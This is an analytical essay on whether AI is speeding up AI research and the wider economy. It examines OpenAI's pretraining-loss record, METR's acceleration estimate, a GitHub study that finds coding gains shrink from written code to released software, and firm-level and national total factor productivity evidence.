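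The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

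This does not mean that research became seven times as fast. The loss had hardly moved for years, so even a small increase in its rate of improvement could multiply that rate several times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being almost three years apart. Yet OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period, mostly through post-training and reasoning.

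Converting loss into effective compute is also difficult, because the answer depends on the floor of the scaling curve from the section on architectures. If the exponent is 0.05, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 requires about 37 times as much effective compute with a floor of zero, and about 9,000 times as much with a floor of 0.5. The curve still gives one reason to take the acceleration seriously, because steady growth in compute should lower the loss by less each year.

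A change in measurement could account for part of the break. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published record may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token even if the model is just as good. If each new token covered 10% more code, the change would add about 0.09 to the loss and hide an equal amount of progress before 2026. Correcting for this would reduce the acceleration from about 7 to about 3.

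The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the whole shape of the graph may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

### Does OpenAI's record support the Anthropic finding?

OpenAI's record makes it more likely that progress really has sped up, because it comes from a different company, uses a different kind of measure, and also shows a break in the trend within the past year or so. Practising for benchmarks would not lower the loss, and OpenAI says that reasoning before answering would not lower it either.

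OpenAI's break matches Anthropic's only loosely. It comes about four months later and concerns only pretraining, while AECI measures finished models. The loss trend also changed sevenfold, but METR finds that the scores of finished models accelerated by a factor of only 1.4 when it includes all developers. Gains from better pretraining may have partly replaced gains that used to come from elsewhere.

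There is little evidence about the cause. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute instead of dates, because a bigger training run lowers the loss even without new ideas. A change in the training data could also affect the loss. The test is entirely code, so adding code to the training mix would probably lower this loss more than it improved the model in general.

OpenAI's forecast suggests that AI's largest contribution hasn't happened yet. Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI had already produced such advances in 2026, he would have less reason to describe them as a future possibility, although agents could still have helped with the engineering. In September, OpenAI said that agents seemed to be "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but it expected the overall pace to rise by less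 than its counts of code and experiments.

### Other possible causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, does not account for the acceleration at Anthropic. Growth in computing capacity doesn't appear to have suddenly sped up across the industry either. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

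A company can still put an unusually large share of its chips into one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raised this possibility because leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. In that case, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's conclusion deserves more weight because METR had access to training data that the analysis lacked, but outsiders still can't calculate how much the larger size contributed.

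Reinforcement learning explains the first acceleration better than the second. Companies started with very little of it, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Suppose it begins at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples. Its share reaches 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. A fourth year like that would take the share above 100%, so reinforcement learning compute has to slow to the growth rate of the total. Popst says the acceleration could be temporary for this reason. Anthropic's progress had not slowed by October 2026, which is some evidence against this, but we don't know what share reinforcement learning had reached by then.

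Tuning models to benchmarks could raise AECI without making the models much more useful. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch AI uses. METR suggests nearly the opposite, that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do. Claude Fable 5.2's record score on Epoch AI's index is evidence that much of the progress is real, since Anthropic doesn't run that index, but companies can tune their models to public benchmarks too.

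A combined trend can speed up even when no individual company does. In Todd's example, the total revenue of frontier companies (excluding Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Growth in the leading ECI scores could speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. AECI avoids this effect because it follows one company over time.

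### How much of it is AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI is the cause.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. That is 38% of current progress, and people, chips and everything else account for the other 62%. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same share gives AI only 0.32, which by itself would make progress about a third faster than before.

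The share of the speedup due to AI is not well defined if the causes multiply each other. Suppose AI makes progress 1.58 times as fast and some other change makes it 1.2 times as fast, for a total of 1.9. Without AI, the pace would drop to 1.2, so AI seems responsible for 78% of the increase. Without the other change, it would drop to 1.58, so that change seems responsible for 36%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each cause makes the other more effective.

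The timing also makes it harder to attribute the acceleration to AI. AECI's faster trend begins in October 2025, when AI was probably not yet helping much. In February 2026, Amodei guessed that coding models had sped up progress by 15–20%. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

If Amodei was right and the pace has stayed at 1.9 since October, AI's part of the extra 0.9 has grown from about 0.2 to 0.7, and the part due to other causes must have shrunk from about 0.7 to 0.2. It would be quite a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out, though it is possible, for instance if the gains from a larger tier of models or from more reinforcement learning were running out just as agents became useful.

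It seems more plausible that the pace has kept rising. In that case, 1.9 would be an average, too high for late 2025 and too low for now. AECI alone is hardly precise enough to show whether the pace has kept rising, since even the average could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8.

People who doubt that AI is the main cause need another explanation for the faster pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, as with the gains from reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. The less AI contributed to the acceleration, the more progress each unit of research effort must now produce, so any effort that AI adds later will also produce more progress than people used to expect.

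## From written code to released software

AI laboratories keep most of their research private, so outsiders can rarely check what a gain in coding leads to. Ordinary software development is easier to study because many projects are public from the first line of code to the finished product. Researchers can then measure output by the software that developers release and people use, which is much closer than lines of code to what TFP is supposed to capture.

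Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. They estimate that three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

### Following developers from code to release

A developer working on a GitHub project changes lines of code in one or more files and saves related changes together as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request to ask other developers to review the commits and add them to the project. From time to time, the project's maintainers publish a release, a packaged version of the software with its own number.

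Autocomplete, the first generation of tools, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, take on a task, work alone and return a pull request.

The team identified users and their start dates mostly from traces of tool use. For example, Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, so the team dated adoption from a developer's first edit to such a file. For autocomplete, the team used Microsoft's records of GitHub Copilot subscriptions in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. The agent users all started in 2025.

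People often try a new tool when they are starting a burst of work, so their output might have risen anyway. The team therefore matched each adopter with someone who never adopted any of the tools but was about as active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a same-year comparison group could have included people who used AI privately. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had died down.

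| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no separate figure | +30% |

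The last column is a sum of effects on different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so no single group of developers raised its commits by 180%. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish releases themselves.

Wordy AI code could explain part of the rise in lines, but not the drop from commits to releases. Developers also don't seem to be splitting the same work into smaller commits, because the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

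### How far to trust the percentages

The study averages each person's percentage change, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as someone who codes all day. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%.

Interactive agents increased commits most among the least active developers, by 217% in the least active quarter compared with 62% in the most active quarter. In a separate calculation, the top tenth of developers by commits made only 12% more commits than before, and the top tenth by releases published no more releases. Full-time engineers at an AI laboratory are probably more like these very active developers than like the average GitHub user.

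As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on people who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any machine. Docker users made 23% more commits and published 12% more releases. Docker itself may have caused some of these increases, so they are an upper limit on how much of the AI effect could come from busy people adopting new tools. For interactive agents, subtracting the Docker figures would still leave 86% more commits, but only 8% more releases. The evidence that agents increase coding is much stronger than the evidence that they increase releases.

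The release figure could also be too low. It counts how many of a developer's recent projects published a release in a given week, whatever the release contained. If agents let a team put twice as many features into each monthly release, the count stays the same.

The study covers only public projects, so it misses most company software. According to Microsoft's records, about three quarters of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025 used it only on private projects. But Chen and Stratton found a similar gap between code and finished tasks in company software teams.

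### More apps, but no more use

A release doesn't benefit anyone until somebody uses it, so the team also collected data from app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google's Play Store, after a long decline, reached a low of about 42,000 a month in early 2025 and have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

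Total use of the new apps did not rise. The team added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores it analysed. A growing share of new apps had almost no audience. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

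Demirer and colleagues conclude that people did not gain from a better choice of apps either, because apps that suited them better would have found at least a small audience. But the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If new iPhone apps went from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Some users may therefore have found better apps, even though total use stayed flat.

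The data can't show why use did not grow. The additional apps may be poor, perhaps because AI makes it easy to publish something that nobody has tested or improved. Or they may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same limited attention. Many are also only a few months old, and an app can take longer than that to gain users.

### The weak-link account

The study attributes the pattern to the weak-link hypothesis, which economists have long used to explain why progress in one part of production can add little to total output. If a team can review only ten pull requests a week, agents that produce a hundred won't get much more software released. People still do most of the testing, reviewing, deciding what to publish and finding users, which limits the gains from faster coding.

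In the study's model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new human effort. The team chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit was an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two inputs, with a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. If that output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the CES function gives

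growth in the next stage's output = (0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the input from the earlier stage then gives 1.43 times as much output. Ten times the input gives 1.59 times as much, and even unlimited input gives no more than that. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the input would give 5.6 times as much output.

The losses add up because code passes through five such steps before release. In the model, doubling the amount of code leads to 8% more releases, and unlimited code to only 9%. By this estimate, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gains possible from faster code-writing alone. A tool that raised output by 20% at the project stage, just before release, would lead to 13% more releases.

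Interactive agents increased pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. If agents only helped people write code, the model would predict gains of about 20% and 9%. Demirer and colleagues take the difference as a sign that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

The 0.25 estimate is less certain than the general pattern. Docker users changed 183% more lines of code, and for an increase of that size the same model predicts 29% more commits and 9% more releases. The actual gains were 23% and 12%, so the model fits Docker users about as well as it fits autocomplete users, even though Docker doesn't write code. Part of the drop from lines to releases may therefore have nothing to do with AI, because line counts can jump whenever people start something new, while releases change slowly.

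### Two elasticities

The GitHub estimate of 0.25 need not conflict with Kwa's inference that the elasticity at Anthropic is at least 0.5, because they measure different kinds of substitution. Kwa's elasticity measures how well code substitutes for everything else a researcher does, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. The GitHub estimate is for substitution between the output of one stage of software production and human effort at the next.

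Extra code may well be easier to use in research than in software for the public, which needs review and maintenance. A script for an experiment may have to run only once, for the person who wanted it.

The methods also differ. Kwa assumes that researchers shift their time to where it is most useful, and he infers the elasticity from how much code they produce. The GitHub estimate assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. If developers spent some of the time they saved on reviewing, part of the gain in releases came from that extra effort, and the true elasticity is below 0.25. If they reviewed less because coding had become more fun, it is above 0.25.

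Neither number is a direct measurement, so the lower one could still apply to an AI laboratory. Suppose it does, and coding used to take half of researchers' time. The table shows the most that unlimited help with coding could then add if AI did nothing for the rest of the job.

| Elasticity | Highest researcher uplift if people keep their old schedule | Highest uplift if they move their time freely |
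|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

At an elasticity of 0.25, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code would produce only about 26% more research if its staff did no more non-coding work than before. Kwa's simple estimate is 183%. Even if staff moved their time freely between coding and other work, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithmic research only about 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. The uplift of 4 that an elasticity of 0.5 allows would make it about 2.1 times as fast. So if the lower elasticity is right, a laboratory could not double the pace of its algorithmic research through coding alone. Any doubling that AI has caused would have to come partly from help with other work, such as analysing experiments, or from better use of compute.

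### Whether working practices will catch up

The figures for a fixed schedule show why how people reorganise their work matters. Demirer thinks the results reflect ways of working designed before AI, Eastwood reports in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Demirer suggests smaller teams, which need less coordination, and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

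In the study's model, unlimited code would raise releases by 9% if effort at the later stages stayed the same. If developers used the time they saved to put 30% more effort into those stages, releases would rise by 42%.

Some developers already describe review as the main constraint. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, points out that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so teams had little reason to slow down the writing. By February 2026 the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a team at Google where the constraint also shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

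The study found little sign in commits that the gain from a given tool grows with experience, as we would expect if people were gradually learning to work differently. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain shrank and levelled off after the first weeks, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The gain from autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same, did not grow. So better models seem to have mattered more than practice, though half a year is a short time for a company to reorganise its teams.

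The 30% figure is also for the tools of 2025 and may be too low for current ones. Agents have improved a lot since then and are more widely used. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects where they are active has more than doubled since late 2025. Agents can take over more of the testing and review, which would raise the number of releases. They can do less to give people more time to try new software, so use may continue to grow more slowly than releases.

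## Total factor productivity of companies that use AI

A company can release more software without becoming more productive if its customers get nothing extra from the releases. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a broader measure because it counts everything a company sells. Several studies now estimate how AI affects the TFP of companies that use it, from banks to builders, but they don't cover the laboratories that develop it.

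### Output that the inputs don't explain

Economists have to estimate a company's TFP because its accounts don't report it. They collect the sales, staff numbers and capital of many companies and fit a production function, often Cobb-Douglas, to the data. The function predicts a company's output from its inputs, and the company's TFP is its actual output divided by the predicted output.

Suppose companies with 100 employees and $20 million of equipment typically sell $30 million of goods a year. If one such company sells $33 million, its TFP is 10% above the norm. The extra 10% may come from better technology, but also from better managers or from long hours, which a headcount doesn't measure.

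Higher prices can also raise measured TFP. Economists usually know a company's revenue but not how many units it sold, so most estimates are of revenue-based TFP. Physical TFP is based on the number of units instead. For example, an agency that translates 10 million words a year at 10 cents a word earns $1 million. If it uses AI to write better advertisements, and then raises its price to 10.5 cents without losing customers or changing its staff and equipment, its revenue-based TFP rises by 5% but its physical TFP stays the same.

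The error can also go the other way. If AI lets the same staff translate 15 million words, but competition pushes the price down to 6.7 cents a word, revenue stays at about $1 million. Physical TFP rises by 50%, but revenue-based TFP hardly changes. Economists can correct for price changes across a whole industry with a price index, but they rarely know what an individual company charges.

### Companies that hired AI specialists

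*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a company's investment in AI by the AI-skilled people it employs. It finds that this investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) reports the paper's main figures: when a company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, its TFP grew by 7.5 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, and its sales per worker by 6.2 points more. Both differences amount to roughly one point a year.

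A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ from the average. The figures therefore compare companies that built up AI staff quickly with those that did so more slowly or not at all. They don't measure the gain from using AI compared with not using it. Extra equipment per worker doesn't seem to explain the result, since it would have raised sales per worker more than it raised TFP.

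Two of the three researchers helped develop this measure of AI investment in a study by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, published in 2024. That team used about 180 million job advertisements to identify the skills that go with machine learning, computer vision and language processing, then searched 235 million résumés to find people with those skills and see where they worked. The 2026 measure also covers generative AI and agents.

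The measure captures little of firms' use of coding assistants. A bank that buys an assistant for 5,000 programmers but hires no AI specialists shows no increase in AI investment. If it hires 50 machine-learning engineers to build a fraud-detection system, the measure rises, even if none of them uses AI to write code. The data also end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. Babina (2026) reviews such data in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* and warns that datasets differ in what they capture, such as whether firms invent AI or use it, and whether they build skills in-house or buy them in. Studies can reach different conclusions for this reason alone.

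Babina and her co-authors attribute the gains to "organisation capital", lasting knowledge of how to run a particular company that is built into its systems and routines. They used job descriptions to judge which jobs create it. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs create it, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina's examples include systems that record a company's own expertise or redesign its processes, and she says the gains build up over several years.

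This also helps explain why the gains appear as TFP. As Sytsma pointed out, accountants treat much of the spending on such knowledge as an operating cost, so measured TFP can fall at first. Later, the knowledge raises revenue but is not counted as an input.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a dip of this kind in US manufacturing between 2017 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI became less productive at first, but the early adopters that got through the dip then grew faster on average. The researchers attribute the dip to real disruption as well as poor measurement, since half-finished goods piled up while factories reorganised. The later gain would look smaller if it included companies that didn't get through the dip.

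### Whether productive companies adopt AI first

Reverse causation is a problem for all comparisons between companies. If productive companies have more money to spend on AI specialists, AI staff and productivity will rise together even if the specialists achieve nothing. The same happens if good managers both hire AI specialists and run everything else well.

There is good evidence that companies that adopt AI differ from other companies to begin with. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that younger and more productive companies use AI more. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that British companies that are good at setting targets are more likely to adopt AI, and that good management mattered more for adopting AI than for other technologies.

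According to Long, the result in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* is not explained by earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic, or shocks to particular industries. Checking earlier trends accounts for companies that were already improving faster before they hired AI staff. But if a new chief executive hired AI specialists and closed loss-making branches in the same year, the company's earlier trend would look ordinary, and the AI staff would get credit for the productivity gains from the closures.

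The 2024 study also addressed this problem, using companies' recruiting ties to universities. Companies tend to recruit from the same universities year after year, and some of these universities were strong in AI research before demand for AI skills rose sharply. Those universities could later train more AI graduates, so companies that already recruited there could hire AI staff more easily, whether or not they were well run. The study found that AI investment increased sales and employment, mainly through new products. This isn't evidence of higher productivity, because a company's sales and staff can grow in proportion.

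Two other findings suggest that the link does not arise only because productive companies hire more AI specialists. The link was absent in the earlier decade, when it should also have appeared if productive companies had always hired more of them. Babina also reports especially strong gains at companies that started with little organisation capital, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were merely a sign of a well-organised company. AI staff therefore probably caused some of the extra growth, but the full 7.5 points are best read as a difference between companies and not as the effect of AI.

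### What finance chiefs report

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, what AI had done for their companies. They ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026. The median company had 118 employees, and 59% of the companies had invested in AI in 2025.

The researchers asked executives how much AI had changed their company's revenue and staff numbers. The difference between the two changes is the gain in revenue per worker. Subtracting the contribution of extra capital leaves the gain in revenue-based TFP. The executives separately estimated how much AI had raised output per worker.

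| Average gain due to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives perceived it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Revenue per worker, from changes in revenue and staff | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Revenue-based TFP | 0.5% | 1.5% |

In 2025, AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.8% in finance and by roughly 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services such as shops and restaurants. Executives in finance and other highly skilled services expected AI to raise it by more than 2% in 2026.

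Extra capital accounts for about 15% of the gains. In the computer boom of the 1990s, capital and TFP contributed about equally, because companies bought their own machines. Most companies now rent AI. Baslandze and colleagues report that subscriptions, services and training make up nearly two thirds of AI spending at small companies and more than half at large ones.

This way of calculating TFP doesn't deduct the cost of the subscriptions, because it counts only labour and capital as inputs. If a company with revenue of $1 million earns $10,000 more from using an AI service that costs $8,000, its revenue-based TFP rises by 1%, although it is only $2,000 better off. This hardly matters for a typical company in the survey, because the median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $35,000 and the median revenue was $46 million. It would matter a great deal for a company that spends as much on AI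 as on staff.

Much of the revenue-based gain could also come from selling more effectively or charging more. The gains were largest at companies that invested in AI to improve their products or reach customers, while companies that invested to cut costs showed no clear gain. Better products are a real improvement, but a company that uses AI to win customers from a competitor may only be using its existing staff and equipment more fully while the competitor's staff and equipment sit idle.

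In at least three quarters of companies, the reported changes in revenue and staff implied no productivity gain for 2025, so the averages reflect gains at a minority. Executives answered in ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3%. If a fifth of companies chose that range and the rest reported no change, the average would be 0.6%. Similarly, in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity at their companies over the past three years. Respondents to that survey expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, less than Baslandze's respondents expected for 2026 alone.

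### The gap between perceived and measured gains

Executives thought AI had raised output per worker three times as much as their own figures for revenue and staff implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that revenue takes time to arrive and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. In all four industry groups, the gain executives perceived for 2025 was close to the revenue gain they expected for 2026.

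That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people supplied both numbers and the second is a forecast. Executives who overestimate AI's effect would probably overestimate next year's revenue too. The survey's respondents have forecast their total sales well in the past, but this doesn't show they can tell how much of those sales is due to AI. Developers in METR's 2025 trial could predict which tasks would take long but still misjudged how AI affected their speed.

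Falling prices could produce the same gap even if respondents made no mistake. If a translation agency translates 50% more words for the same revenue, its head could truthfully report a large rise in output per worker and no rise in revenue per worker. The survey can't separate these explanations, and even its lower figure is an opinion about what AI caused, not a measurement from company accounts.

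### Why profits have moved less

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. In the survey, 37% said that AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, although more organisations now use AI on a large scale. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant.

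Yet 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. Some of the time they save probably doesn't benefit their company. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* describes a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, in which active users of an AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other tasks. Staff may well have welcomed the extra time, but a company that pays the same wages for the same output gains neither TFP nor profit.

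TFP can also rise without raising profit. Competition may force a company to pass its savings on to customers, or its staff may get higher pay. Spending on AI also reduces profit, and one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

The 37% is consistent with the other two studies because it is the share of respondents who saw an effect of any size on profit. If AI raised revenue per worker by 1.6% at 37% of companies and did nothing for the rest, the average would be 0.6%, the same as in the executives' survey for 2025. An extra percentage point of growth a year at companies that hired AI specialists unusually fast would be easily compatible with that average.

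The studies also cover different companies and periods. Babina and her co-authors followed listed US companies for six years, long enough for slow gains to appear. Many companies in the executives' survey had only just started using AI, and fewer than half of the small ones had invested in it by the end of 2025. If these companies are like the manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied, some will become less productive before they improve.

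Nearly three quarters of respondents in McKinsey's most successful group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the idea that companies benefit from AI through organisation capital, but reverse causation is a problem here too, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning their work and making a profit.

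### AI laboratories

No one has published a TFP figure for an AI laboratory. Baslandze and colleagues chose to study typical companies rather than AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed on a stock exchange between 2018 and 2024, so a study of listed companies could not include them. Google's parent company was listed, but its accounts combine Google DeepMind with search and advertising.

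Even complete accounts would not show how much AI raises a laboratory's research productivity, because revenue is a poor measure of research. Suppose a laboratory earns $10 billion from its current models and spends $5 billion on developing the next one. If AI makes its researchers twice as productive, the laboratory gets twice as much research for the same $5 billion. Its revenue and inputs stay the same that year, so its measured TFP does too.

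The gain might appear once the new model is on sale, but so would the effects of everything else that influences sales. If revenue grew tenfold in a year while inputs grew fivefold, revenue-based TFP would double. Part of that increase could come from AI's help with research, and part from businesses discovering what the models can do or from a lack of good competitors.

The cost of the laboratory's own agents is also hard to determine. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026. If a researcher costs $1,200 a day, adding agents at that price triples the daily cost, so the researcher has to produce three times as much to keep productivity level. If the agents cost OpenAI a quarter of the list price, 1.5 times as much is enough. An outsider would need to know the agents' true cost and the cost of the chips that run the experiments to tell whether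 a given increase in research had raised or lowered productivity.

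## Total factor productivity of whole economies

A company can raise its TFP by winning customers from a competitor, but the country gains nothing if the competitor loses as much. National TFP avoids this problem, but it covers the whole economy, and statisticians don't record AI's effect on it separately, so economists have to estimate that effect.

### Where AI enters the official figures

*Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), an annual release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reports that inflation-adjusted output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. BLS weights these to get growth of 1.7% in combined inputs. Subtracting that from output growth leaves TFP growth of 0.8%, after rounding. Hours worked rose by only 0.4%, and the rest of the growth in labour input came from changes in the age, education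 and sex of the workforce. If a company replaces beginners with older or better-educated staff, its labour input rises even if total hours stay the same.

AI can affect both the inputs and the remainder, TFP. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026) explain in *AI and the rise of software investment* that BLS captures AI through software, which may be ready-made, made to order or written by the business itself. This software counts as capital. So do the servers that AI models run on and research and development (R&D), which makes up most of the cost of developing new models. Suppose a bank's AI software costs $1 million a year. If it adds $1 million to the bank's output, the whole gain counts as a contribution of capital. If it adds $3 million, the other $2 million appears as TFP.

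Software investment is a poor guide to AI use, though. Maharaj and colleagues suggest that its rapid growth from 2021 to 2024 may be a sign of AI. But in one of their examples, the publishing industries (which include software publishers), investment in ready-made and self-written software more than doubled in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year, so generative AI can hardly explain the jump.

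### What the latest figures can show

| Period | US TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 1.5% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 0.8% |

TFP has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years, but more slowly than between 2000 and 2007, long before generative AI. The average since 2019 also includes the pandemic. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows TFP rising by 3.9% in 2021 and falling by 1.1% in 2022. Nobody could recognise an AI effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year among swings this large. Revisions can be as large as that effect. An earlier release of BLS's *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs* put TFP growth for 2024 at 1.3%, which BLS has since raised to 1.5%.

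The industry figures don't clearly show an effect of AI either. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that retail trade and agriculture led TFP growth in 2024. In 2025 TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. However, TFP contributed 0.3 percentage points a year more to growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and professional and technical services supplied 0.2 points of that increase, which fits an AI effect. But that industry includes law and accounting firms as well as computer systems design, and more than half of 2019–24 came before ChatGPT.

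Output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker grew by an average of 7.68% a year from 2010 to 2026, so only about 6 percentage points of the latest rise are unusual.

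Much of the excess could be due to data centres, which need a lot of equipment and few workers. In 2024 the sector's output rose by 4.1% while its labour input fell by 0.9%, so output per unit of labour rose by about 5%. But according to BLS's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*, the sector's TFP grew by only 0.8%, because its capital grew by 6.5% and it also bought more services and materials. BLS research finds a similar pattern across the economy, with industries more exposed to AI showing faster growth in labour productivity but also becoming more capital-intensive.

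### The share of tasks times the cost saved

Since the official figures can't isolate AI, economists estimate its effect from studies of individual tasks. The best-known estimate is in Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a small gain in one part of the economy raises national TFP in proportion to that part's size:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

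Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculates each of these from two other numbers. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, and employers will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). On these tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour is a little over 53% of total costs, so the total saving is 14.4%. The result is

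4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu's estimate is for the total gain over a decade, which is about 0.07% a year. He thinks it may be too high, because the studies behind it cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure, lowers the ten-year estimate to less than 0.53%.

The 27% saving is out of date. The economist Ali Merali discusses it in a 2024 paper on translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. It is the average of a 14% gain in one study, which used a model that a company introduced in 2020–21, and a 40% gain in another, which used an early version of ChatGPT. The second model probably took about ten times as much compute to train.

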